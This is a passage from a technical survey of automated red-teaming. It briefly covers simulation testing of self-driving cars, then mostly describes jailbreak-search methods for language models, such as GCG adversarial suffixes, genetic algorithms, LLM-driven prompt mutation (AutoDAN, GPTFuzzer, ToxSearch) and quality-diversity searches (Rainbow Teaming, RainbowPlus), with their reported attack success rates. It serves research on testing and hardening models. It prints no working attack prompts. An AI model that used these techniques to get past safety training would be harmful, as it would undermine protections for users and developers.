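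Of the eight track runs of scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track, compared with one of the 15 other runs. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing tests, which matters because setting up the track took about eight people half a day. But the eight runs cover only two scenarios, so five in eight is a rough figure. The scenarios came from plain sampling, and a search that optimized harder for the worst score might exploit more of the simulator's errors. We can't tell from this experiment how many of the failures found by such a search would also occur on the track.

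The only collision occurred in the run with a minimum distance of 2.06 metres. Two other runs had lower minimum distances without a collision, because distance was measured from the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from its front but only 0.95 metres from its side. The robustness value measured the written requirement correctly, but these near misses scored worse than the crash. Measuring from the car's surface would fix this, and Fremont and colleagues planned to do so.

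Their recordings also suggest why the car failed. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, it alternated between yielding and trying to pass, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Engineers can investigate faults like these even if the simulated distances are inaccurate.

When Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs with the measured timings, the car's simulated path still deviated from the real one by 5 to 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. Repeated simulations of the same test also differed. The simulator was deterministic, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. They suggest preferring tests whose results vary little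 between simulations, because those results are more likely to recur on the track. The probability model in adaptive stress testing helps with unrealistic behaviour by pilots or pedestrians, but it cannot correct errors in the simulator's physics or sensor readings.

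## From gradient search to evolved prompts for language models

An attack on a chatbot, unlike one on a text classifier, doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that no change to the wording should make a harmful answer acceptable, so the search may add any text to a request, including nonsense. The set of allowed inputs is therefore enormous. It is also much harder to search than a set of images.

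PGD can change pixels in small steps, but a search over tokens can only replace one token with another. A single replacement can change the response completely, as when "now" becomes "not". The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, so it is a poor guide to what a replacement will do.

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be changed gradually. Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to attack a model by adjusting the embeddings directly. But the adjusted numbers typically match no real tokens, a problem DeepCheck also had with film reviews, and public chatbots accept only text. The hard part was therefore finding real tokens that would fool the model.

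### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It attaches a suffix of 20 tokens to a request and tries to make the model begin its reply with a chosen target text. If x is the request with its suffix and t₁, …, t_H are the tokens of the target, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}).$$

The harm score is −L(x). When the request is harmful, the target is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that starts this way usually continues, so the search doesn't have to specify the rest of the answer. Restating the request keeps the search from settling on a suffix that changes the subject to get the model to agree.

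As a harmless example, suppose the correct answer to an arithmetic question is 25, and the search's target reply is "The answer is 42". The table gives the probability of each target token, assuming each word is one token.

| | The | answer | is | 42 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a swap | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 7.9 |
| After a swap | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 5.6 |

The model will almost certainly answer 25 in both cases, so a pass-or-fail score would not show that the swap helped, but the lower loss does. The searcher needs the model's token probabilities to compute the loss.

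With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about a million single swaps, too many to test at every step. For each of the 20 positions, GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement token would change the loss, and keeps the 256 most promising. It picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random and runs the model on each to compute the actual loss. As the algorithm is written, it then applies the best of the 512, even if the resulting suffix is slightly worse than the current one.

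Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps, so one run tested 256,000 candidates. GCG needs this many because the gradient only indicates which swaps might help, and GCG has to run the model on each candidate to check. In effect, GCG is a loop of mutation and selection with a population of one that uses the gradient to propose mutations.

The way a search proposes swaps can greatly affect its success rate. An older method called AutoPrompt also ranks swaps by gradient, but it chooses one position before each step and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt and GCG the same number of candidates and measured how often each made a model output an exact harmful sentence. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, AutoPrompt succeeded in 3% of cases and GCG in 57%. On Vicuna, another open model, the rates were 25% and 88%.

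GCG can also search for a single suffix that works on many requests. It sums their losses and adds a new request only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. A suffix developed on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2.

Some suffixes developed on open models also worked on the commercial chatbots of 2023. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted it as a success if any of them worked. The success rates were 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. They caution that the attack may have transferred so well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's responses. Transfer got worse in the second half of a run, probably because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the open models. All these chatbots are obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

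Most of GCG's suffixes are unreadable, which makes them easy to detect, although some contain recognisable phrases. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 45% to zero.

### Evolving strings of tokens

Without the gradient, GCG needs another way to propose good token swaps. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used an ordinary genetic algorithm that proposes changes at random. Each candidate is a suffix of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, initially random. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks two candidates at random and takes the fitter one. Crossover cuts two parents at the same point and exchanges their ends, and mutation replaces random tokens with other random tokens. The best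 fifth of the population survives unchanged.

Open Sesame works without token probabilities. A candidate's fitness is the similarity between embeddings of the model's reply and the target opening, averaged over 50 requests that the algorithm redraws every generation. With populations of 10 to 30 and 100 generations, a search took 50,000 to 150,000 queries.

The resulting suffixes had success rates above 90% on new requests to Vicuna and Llama 2 in every setting. The search clearly found suffixes that controlled how replies began, but it is unclear how often the replies were harmful. Lapid and colleagues told the models to open with one phrase if they knew the answer and another if they didn't. They counted a reply as a success if it contained the first phrase and no stock refusal. One of their published successes opens with the first phrase and then describes ordinary pest control.

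Bonin, Cusin and colleagues (2025), in *A Genetic Algorithm Framework for Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, ran a more careful test of whether keeping a population of candidates helps. They compared a genetic algorithm with a random search that three of Square Attack's developers had published in 2024. The random search keeps a single suffix and changes four neighbouring tokens at a time. Both methods began with the same hand-written instructions, optimised a 25-token suffix and could test 50,000 candidates. The target was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

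The genetic algorithm resembles Open Sesame, with one-point crossover and an 8% chance of replacing each token, or two tokens per suffix on average. A suffix's fitness is the probability that the reply starts with one chosen word of agreement, summed over one to five training requests. This takes less computation than comparing whole replies but requires access to token probabilities.

With two or more training requests, the genetic algorithm's suffixes worked on 80% to 90% of 50 new requests in the median run. The random search had a median success rate above 50% in only one of five settings. With only the hand-written instructions and no suffix, the model had refused all the new requests.

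However, these figures count only replies that start with the chosen word. When Bonin and colleagues also accepted two other common openings, the median for both methods rose above 80% in every setting. The random search had therefore often got the model to agree, but with a different opening. The genetic algorithm still had the higher median each time, so its population probably helped, but much less than the first count suggests. Neither count measures whether the replies are harmful.

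### Starting from prompts that people wrote

Random tokens are a poor starting point for a search meant to produce readable prompts, so AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak prompt that people had written and shared. GPT-4 rewrites this prompt several times to create the initial population, which a genetic algorithm then evolves at two levels.

At the upper level, AutoDAN treats each candidate prompt as a list of sentences. Crossover swaps runs of sentences between two prompts, and mutation uses GPT-4 to reword a prompt. At the lower level, AutoDAN gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words in other prompts with higher-scoring near-synonyms. It runs five rounds of word replacement for each round of sentence exchange. The fitness is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so AutoDAN needs token probabilities but no gradients.

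Liu and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested each version on Llama 2 with 520 harmful requests. They also tested the prompts developed on Llama 2 against GPT-3.5. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Version | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompt, no search | 2% | 0.4% |
| Genetic algorithm from a plain prompt | 27% | 30% |
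| Same, from the human-written prompt | 42% | 45% |
| Same, with rewording by GPT-4 | 56% | 62% |
| Same, with word replacement | 61% | 66% |

This is some of the best evidence on how much a seed contributes. The human-written prompt almost never worked alone, but starting from it instead of a plain prompt raised the success rate on Llama 2 by 14 percentage points. The plain prompt was about as long and told the model to answer every question, so the comparison is between a good seed and an ordinary one, not random text.

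AutoDAN's prompts succeeded less than 1% of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They also did poorly on Llama 2 when it had its developer's protective instructions. Liu and colleagues compare this failure to a vanishing gradient. Presumably nearly all the candidates scored about equally badly, so the algorithm had no basis for choosing among them.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design of the software fuzzer AFL and starts from a larger collection of seeds: 77 human-written templates, each with a blank for the request. In every round, GPTFuzzer picks a template, has ChatGPT change it, fills in the blank and sends the result to the target model. A small classifier trained on 7,700 hand-labelled replies checks whether the attack worked. GPTFuzzer adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest.

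ChatGPT can write a new template in the same style, merge two templates (crossover), add text to a template, shorten it or rephrase it.

Because the templates differed greatly in quality, GPTFuzzer learns which ones deserve more attempts. A standard rule for such choices gives each template the score

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n + 1}},$$

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is how often the search has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets how much to favour neglected templates. Suppose c is 0.5 and N is 100. A template with an average reward of 0.3 after 20 attempts scores 0.63, while one with an average of 0.1 after 3 attempts scores 0.86. The search picks the weaker template because it has had so few chances.

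Yu and colleagues were concerned that this rule could still select the descendants of one early success too often. GPTFuzzer therefore arranges templates in a family tree and applies the rule at each level on the way down. It sometimes stops early to pick an ancestor, and it reduces the reward for successes deep in the tree.

The human-written templates were very effective against some models. The best one worked on 99 of 100 questions to ChatGPT. It worked on only 20 to Llama 2, where 47 of the 77 templates never worked. GPTFuzzer reached success rates above 90% on both models, even when it started from templates that had failed. Its score is pass or fail, so the search has no guidance until a template passes. Working templates must therefore have been fairly common among the variations ChatGPT wrote of the failed ones, which suggests that a model's resistance to known jailbreaks was a poor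 predictor of its resistance to close variants.

Neither AutoDAN nor GPTFuzzer uses symbolic seeding, since their seeds are pieces of text that people found to be useful.

### Language models as mutation operators

Before language models could rewrite text well, searches mutated text in two main ways. Changing characters or tokens at random, as in AFL or Open Sesame, mostly produces gibberish. Replacing words with synonyms from a list, as in the 2018 attack on film reviews, keeps the text readable but can't restructure a sentence or introduce a new idea.

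A language model can rewrite an entire prompt and keep it readable, so the search wastes fewer queries on broken text. A researcher can create a new operator by writing an instruction, and the same instruction gives different results because the model samples its output. Crossover can also combine the ideas in two prompts, whereas joining the start of one to the end of the other often produces nonsense.

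Liu and colleagues measured part of this benefit on 100 requests to Llama 2. AutoDAN without word replacement succeeded on 51% of the requests when GPT-4 wrote the initial variations, and on 33% when random synonym replacement produced them. During the search that followed, GPT-4 had only a 1% chance of mutating each prompt in a given round, so much of the gain from using a language model may have come from a varied starting population rather than from mutation.

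*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) introduces EvoTox, which uses a language model for all its mutations. The model repeatedly rephrases a seed prompt to make the target's responses more toxic, and a separate classifier scores those responses. EvoTox beat its baselines on five models with between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Human raters found the prompts natural and similar to real conversation. Such prompts may be more useful to a developer than GCG's suffixes, because an ordinary user could write something like them.

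Using a language model to mutate prompts also has disadvantages. Each mutation requires an extra model call, and GPTFuzzer's experiments used over 300 million tokens of ChatGPT queries. A model that writes fluent sentences is unlikely to produce anything like a GCG suffix, so a target that withstands evolved prompts might still fail on strange strings of tokens. A model with safety training may also refuse to write the mutation.

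### ToxSearch and its operators

Shelar and Desell report results for each of ToxSearch's 12 operators, which shows how much such refusals matter. The search starts with 100 questions from public collections of harmful questions. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B writes most of the variations, and another answers them. Google's Perspective API, a moderation tool, then rates the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1.

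The loop is "steady-state", meaning new questions join the existing population instead of replacing it. Each generation has two or three parents. ToxSearch applies all ten mutation operators to every parent and both crossover operators to every pair, which makes 22 attempts with two parents and 36 with three.

Early versions of ToxSearch had a fixed population size, quickly converged on one topic and failed to find toxic responses. Shelar and Desell therefore let the population grow and set its thresholds relative to the best score so far. A question is an elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score, and ToxSearch removes it if it scores 3% of the best or less. If the best score is 0.60, every question that scores at least 0.42 is an elite. Several topics can then survive together, whereas near-copies of the top-scoring question might fill a fixed number of places.

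ToxSearch chooses parents based on recent progress. It normally picks one elite question and one other. If the best score hasn't improved for five generations, it picks one elite and two others to add variety. If the average score is falling, it picks two elites and one other.

Shelar and Desell ran the search ten times, for 50 generations each. The table gives the share of each operator's attempts that failed, because the model refused or didn't follow the instruction, and the share that produced an elite. The last column leaves out failures and duplicates.

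| Operator | Failed attempts | Elites, all attempts | Elites, valid attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Mask a word and fill the gap | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Negate the statement | 18.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Translate into Hindi and back | 20.1% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Add a harmful concept | 39.3% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
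| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Change the style | 40.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Add typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Imitate the ten best questions | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Crossover: merge two questions | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Crossover: pair similar sentences | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small changes to words work best on a limited budget, and they recommend imitating the best questions only sparingly because the results vary widely and the method often fails. The table doesn't fully support this advice. Imitation produced the most elites per attempt, even counting its failures, and its scores varied slightly less than those of most other operators. It might still be a poor choice if it mostly produces close variants of existing elites, but the table doesn't measure that.

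The ranking of operators by elite rate is also uncertain. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Shelar and Desell found only one pair of operators whose overall elite rates differed significantly, compared with 34 pairs for failure rates. The best-supported result is therefore about which instructions Llama 3.1 8B will follow when it writes the mutations, and the operators might well rank differently with another model.

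For every operator, the average child scored lower than its parent, usually by 0.06 to 0.08, which is normal in evolutionary search.

To test transfer, Shelar and Desell collected 437 distinct elites and tried each one once on six other models. They measured the toxicity of the answers rather than an attack success rate. The mean was 0.34 on the original model and between 0.16 and 0.24 on the others, a drop of 30% to 54%, which Shelar and Desell describe as roughly half on most models. Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had the highest means. Shelar and Desell claim in their conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family, but one of the two smaller Llama models had the lowest mean. The two smaller Llama models also refused far more often, on 26% and 44% of the questions, while the other four refused about 1% or less.

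Part of the drop may come from how the elites were selected rather than from the change of model. ToxSearch scores each question on a single, partly random answer, and the mean of 0.34 appears to be calculated from the same scores used to select the elites. If so, questions that scored high by chance probably inflated the mean, and the prompts may transfer better than the drop suggests.

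## Searching for many different failures at once

A search for the single worst input often ends with many versions of one weakness. Suppose the flawed adder from the first section also adds 1 to the answer whenever the two numbers are equal. The carry flaw can cause errors of up to 10,100, so pairs that trigger it soon fill the population, and a pair with an error of 1 has almost no chance of surviving. A developer who relied on this search would fix the carries and release a model that still gets 20000 + 20000 wrong. Searching again after each repair would help, as it did with KataGo, but every round takes another search and another repair.

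Quality-diversity search looks for different failures in one run. It keeps the best candidate of each kind, even if candidates of another kind score much higher.

### One winner per cell

The most common method is MAP-Elites, which Nguyen and colleagues used to evolve an image for every class. The designer first chooses some features of an input and divides them into a grid. If d(x) is the cell that input x belongs to, the task becomes

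$$\text{for every cell } z, \text{ maximise } h(f(x)) \text{ over } x \in X \text{ with } d(x) = z.$$

A harmless example is a grid with two risk categories, wrong sums and wrong dates, and two styles, direct questions and short stories. An input's harm score is the share of ten runs in which the model answers wrongly. The search starts with a direct question about a sum, which scores 0.2, and a story about a date, which scores 0.1. The other two cells are empty.

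In each round, MAP-Elites mutates a random prompt from the grid. It places the new prompt in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring prompt.

| Round | Parent | Child's cell | Child's score | Occupant's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sum, question | sum, story | 0.1 | empty | child moves in |
| 2 | sum, story | sum, story | 0.6 | 0.1 | child replaces occupant |
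| 3 | sum, story | date, story | 0.4 | 0.1 | child replaces occupant |
| 4 | date, story | sum, story | 0.5 | 0.6 | search discards child |
| 5 | date, story | date, question | 0.2 | empty | child moves in |

The search discards the child in round 4, even though it scores higher than anything in the other three cells, and keeps the much weaker child in round 5. An ordinary search that kept the two highest scorers would have ended with two stories about sums, scoring 0.6 and 0.5. Another benefit appears in round 3, where a story that worked for sums became a good starting point for dates.

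### Grids of prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to language models. Its grid crossed ten risk categories, such as fraud and violence, with ten styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells held one prompt.

Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell for each new prompt before mutating the parent, favouring cells whose prompts have done badly so far. A language model then rewrites the parent to fit that cell's category and style. Choosing the cell first keeps the model from neglecting whole categories, and no classifier has to sort the new prompts. But each prompt's label records only what the model was asked to write, and the rewrite may not fit that category.

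A judge model decides whether the child takes the cell by comparing the target's responses to the child and to the occupant and picking the more harmful one. It votes several times, with the order of the responses swapped. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to numerical scores partly because once a score reaches its maximum, the search can't recognise a better prompt.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all of which are now old models. GPT-4 judged the responses and counted any unsafe one as a success. A second classifier, which required the response to match the cell's risk category, gave similar results.

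Two simpler versions did worse against Llama 2. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cells. Moving prompts between cells therefore helped the search, as in round 3 above.

Samvelyan and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) models on the prompts they had found. They report that this made the models more resistant to unseen attacks and to new rounds of Rainbow Teaming, without making them less capable or helpful. Earlier attempts to retrain digit and film review classifiers on evolved inputs had not made them harder to attack. The variety of the prompts may explain some of the difference, but this is only a guess because the models and training methods also differed greatly.

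Keeping only one prompt per cell yields few prompts from thousands of queries. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. Each prompt's score is the probability that a judge model gives to the label "unsafe", and a cell keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6, even if it scores lower than those already there. Each round also tries up to 20 mutations.

Dang and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 rounds from six sets of starting prompts. The table gives averages over the six sets. Diversity here is 1 minus the overlap in individual words between prompts, so a higher number means more varied wording.

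| Target | Success, Rainbow Teaming | Success, RainbowPlus | Diversity, Rainbow Teaming | Diversity, RainbowPlus | Prompts kept by RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 71% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 8,100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 7,165 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 6,370 |
| Ministral 8B | 59% | 88% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 10,418 |

Rainbow Teaming kept 100 prompts each time. RainbowPlus was faster on two models and slower on the other two, and took about 5 to 11 hours.

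The gap in success rates probably exaggerates the advantage of RainbowPlus. Rainbow Teaming keeps the best prompt for each cell even if that prompt fails, whereas RainbowPlus keeps only prompts that a judge has classified as unsafe. A larger judge from the same family then measured success. RainbowPlus also tested many more prompts per round than the original Rainbow Teaming design. Rainbow Teaming did far worse here than in its developers' tests, which used a much larger model to mutate prompts.

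Dang and colleagues computed the diversity figures on only the best prompt in each cell, leaving out the extra prompts, because comparing thousands of prompts with each other takes too much computation. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether RainbowPlus found thousands of distinct attacks or a hundred attacks with many close variants each.

In another test, on 400 standard harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 94% across ten open models, mostly from 2023, but on 29% against GPT-4o Mini and 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano. A rival method, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano. A high success rate on weak models is therefore a poor guide to the success rate on stronger ones.

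### Species instead of a grid

A grid can hold only the kinds of failure its designer listed. Speciation instead groups candidates by similarity as the search produces them, and keeps the best members of each group, or species. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) added speciation to ToxSearch and called the result ToxSearch-S.

ToxSearch-S measures the distance between two prompts u and v partly by their meaning and partly by the responses they provoke:

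$$d(u,v) = 0.7 \cdot \frac{1 - e_u \cdot e_v}{2} + 0.3 \cdot \frac{\lVert s_u - s_v \rVert}{\sqrt{8}}.$$

Here e is a prompt's embedding, scaled to length 1, and s is a list of eight scores that a moderation tool gives the response for qualities such as toxicity. Both parts range from 0 to 1.

The highest-scoring prompt in a species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if its distance to that leader is below 0.25. For example, if the embeddings have a similarity of 0.4 and the responses differ by 0.1, the distance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24, and the prompt joins. If the similarity were 0.3 instead, the distance would be 0.275, and the prompt would go into a reserve pool. Five similar prompts in the pool can form a new species.

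Each species holds at most 25 prompts, so a successful species can't crowd out the others. A species that supplies parents for seven generations without improving its best score stops supplying them, which saves queries.

In five runs of 50 generations, ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for ToxSearch, and its prompts covered more topics. Each run ended with 12 to 28 species. But the peak is the highest score from any run, so luck may have raised it. Below the extremes, the two methods' scores were almost the same, with 95% of prompts scoring below about 0.30 for ToxSearch-S and 0.31 for ToxSearch.

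The advantage did not reappear in a larger comparison. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus seven times each, with 1,000 scored responses per run. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak score, although the differences were not statistically significant.

Two measures of variety among the 50 most toxic prompts of each run gave conflicting results. RainbowPlus had the largest average distance between prompts, and each of its runs scored higher than every run of the other two methods. ToxSearch-S had more clusters than RainbowPlus, where a cluster is a group of at least three prompts close together. Fifty prompts with nothing in common would have a large average distance and no clusters, so the two measures reward nearly opposite things. The comparison that would show whether species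 help is between ToxSearch-S and plain ToxSearch, which did not differ significantly on either measure.

The distributed version shortens the running time by having one process keep track of the species while several others write prompts, run the target and score the responses. The median time for 1,000 responses fell from 12.8 hours to 7.0 with two workers and 4.0 with four. Peak toxicity did not change reliably.

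*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) then varied how the search forms species. Shelar and Desell compared prompts by their embeddings or with a model that estimates whether each prompt logically implies the other. They grouped prompts either around leaders, as before, or by chains of neighbours. With chains, prompts A and C can belong to the same species because both are close to B, even if they are far from each other.

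Each version ran ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. A typical run with species took 18 to 22 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. The harm score was a moderation tool's rating of how strongly the response concerned illicit activity.

| Comparison | Grouping | Median number of species | Median score of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no species | – | 0.60 |
| embeddings | leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
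| embeddings | chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| implication | leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| implication | chains | 2 | 0.80 |

Grouping by chains looks better than grouping by leaders, but ten runs were too few to establish this. The version with two species tied for the highest score, so the number of species doesn't indicate how well a search does. It also indicates little about variety. The top 50 prompts became more alike during the search in every version, and neither way of grouping slowed this consistently.

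The versions did differ in how many topics they kept. With embeddings and chains, the species whose best prompts scored above 0.9 came from 20 topics. With implication and chains, 70 prompts outside any species scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of the prompts traced back to one starting question.

### Mutations that repeat themselves

A search can lose variety even without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model mutate a short program over 300 successive steps, and they removed selection by accepting every valid change. The programs were written in a small language made for the purpose and controlled an agent on a grid. The researchers ran 150 of these chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs.

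They counted how many structural forms each chain visited, treating two programs as the same form if they differed only in details such as "left" for "right". In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 forms. A classical operator, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, visited about 143. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between a few programs.

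The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. With one wording, the model visited an average of 140 forms over 30 further chains, about as many as the classical operator. With another, which asked for "a small mutation", the average was 1.7. Results also varied between models, and models produced more variety when they reasoned before answering.

Gurkan and colleagues studied programs rather than prompts, and selection might push a search out of such loops. Still, Rainbow Teaming, RainbowPlus and ToxSearch all depend on language models to write their mutations, so the finding is a good reason to test an instruction before building a search on it. A chain of a few hundred mutations without selection is enough for this test and requires no queries to the target. The finding also supports Rainbow Teaming's practice of naming a new category and style for every mutation,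 which gives the mutating model a different instruction each time.

### The designer's idea of variety

The main objection to all these methods is that the designer chooses the categories or distances that define variety, so the variety in a search's results may come from those choices. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026), for example, combines one of six strategies with one of six text encodings to make each attack, then sorts the attacks into a grid by strategy, encoding and prompt length, with six bins for each. Strategy and encoding are parts of the attack itself, so mutation will spread the attacks across those two axes whether the target has many weaknesses or one.

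The search filled 36 of the 216 cells and found almost no new ones after about generation 20. A cell counts as filled even if the model refused, so a filled cell is not necessarily a vulnerability. Against one of the four models, all six strategies got the same middling score, so the search had no higher-scoring strategy to build on. The search was also small, at no more than 900 prompts per model. The judge, which looked for refusal phrases, misclassified about 12% of a sample of responses.

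Species formed during the search have the same problem. Shelar and Desell grouped their 100 starting questions using different weights for meaning and response. Putting all the weight on meaning produced no species, while the standard weights produced seven, a 60–40 split ten, and equal weights five. In the distributed runs, moving from one process to four workers raised the median number of species from 19 to 40. The target, starting questions and budget stayed the same, so the extra species can't be extra weaknesses in the model.

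The best reply is to check the groups against evidence that the search did not use. Shelar and Desell did this for 3,139 prompts from earlier runs, using each prompt's ancestry, a different embedding model and their own reading of the doubtful cases. With embeddings and chains, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were in a species about some other topic, compared with 80.6% with implication and chains. A tester can therefore find out that some definitions of variety are much worse than others. A grid of risk categories has a further defence, because a developer has to prevent fraud and violence separately whether or not they share a cause inside the model. One working prompt in each category is therefore useful even if the categories are arbitrary.

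Neither defence shows that two prompts exploit different weaknesses. Repairing the weakness behind one prompt and then testing the other comes closer. In KataGo, blocking the first flaw did not stop the second, so the two were separate under any definition of similarity. With a language model, one could fine-tune on the prompts from one cell and then retry the prompts from the others. Some would probably stop working, since Samvelyan and colleagues found that fine-tuning also protected models against attacks they had not trained on. The prompts that still worked would be much better evidence of separate weaknesses than a count of cells or species.

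## Seeding with symbolic parts and whole attack programs

The searches in the last two sections start from text, and none of them uses a constraint solver. Solvers struggle even with networks far smaller than a language model, and they need weights that a black-box searcher can't see. Researchers who want symbolic structure therefore use a grammar, typed parts or a program to describe how an attack input is put together, and they don't analyse the model itself.

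### Inputs built from typed parts

Suppose the target is a chatbot that should add numbers correctly, and the harm score is the share of ten runs in which it answers wrongly. A small grammar could generate the questions:

```
question → frame "add" number "and" number
frame    → nothing | "A shopkeeper asks:" | "Answer in French:"
number   → digits | words | "twice" number
```

A vertical bar means "or". The last rule refers to itself, so a number can be "40", "forty", "twice forty" or "twice twice forty". If the grammar allows "twice" at most two times in a row, each number has six forms, and the grammar produces 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 forms of question, all of them proper questions, before anyone picks the values.

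The types also determine which pieces a search can exchange. If the parents are "Add 17 and twice 40" and "A shopkeeper asks: add nineteen and 6", crossover can replace a number in one parent with a number from the other, which might give "Add nineteen and twice 40". Cutting both texts at random words and joining the ends could give "Add 17 and twice asks: add nineteen and 6", which wastes a query.

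A search can also add new parts to its vocabulary. If questions containing "twice nineteen" keep scoring well, the search can store that phrase as a part, and a single mutation can then insert it anywhere a number fits.

*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to a real model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, without using gradients or a second language model. Its parts are phrases, blocks of tokens, separators and target instructions. Each candidate is a stack-based program, a list of instructions that either put a part on a stack or combine parts already there. These programs are convenient to evolve because an interpreter can skip any instruction that lacks the parts it needs, so a random change rarely breaks the whole program. When a block of tokens repeatedly scores well, the search turns it into a named phrase, like "twice nineteen" above.

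The six runs differed only in the pool of parts available to the search. A curated pool of 5,000 tokens led to 40 promoted phrases and covered 53.3% of one category of exploit. A random pool of the same size led to no promoted phrases, so the choice of parts must matter a great deal, at least for this model.

This is one of the few experiments on a language model that combines symbolic parts with a true evolutionary algorithm, but it covers one small model from 2024 and apparently one run per pool. A promoted phrase is also not necessarily a successful attack. Any prior knowledge the curators had of which tokens disturb Llama 3 reduces how much of the result can be credited to the search.

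### Chains of transformations

In *h4rm3l*, the parts are operations on text instead of pieces of text. Each takes a string and returns a string, so any two can be chained, and their order can change the result. Suppose one operation writes numbers as lower-case words and another capitalizes every letter. Applied in that order, they turn "add 2 and 3" into "ADD TWO AND THREE". In the opposite order, they produce "ADD two AND three". A library of 20 operations allows 8,420 chains of up to three, not counting variations in their settings.

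A chain p can be applied to any request x, so its score is an average over requests:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[H(x, f(p(x)))\right].$$

Here f is the target model, and H is 1 if the judge considers the response harmful and 0 if not.

h4rm3l's search resembles evolution but uses a language model to write the new programs. In each round, the language model sees 15 example programs from a pool and writes 20 more. The search tests each valid one on five harmful requests and adds it to the pool if it scores above the pool's average.

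The developers compared three ways of picking the 15 examples: at random, by the examples' own success, and by the success of programs that the language model wrote after seeing them. The last method gives each example a random priority drawn from the distribution

$$\mathrm{Beta}\left(1 + \sum_i s_i,\; 1 + \sum_i (1 - s_i)\right),$$

where the sᵢ are the success rates of its offspring. An example whose three offspring scored 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 draws from Beta(2.8, 2.2), which has a mean of 0.56. One whose offspring scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 draws from Beta(1.4, 3.6), with a mean of 0.28, even if the example itself works well. An unused example has a mean of 0.5 and a wide spread, so it often gets a turn. Both methods that used success rates found better attacks than random selection.

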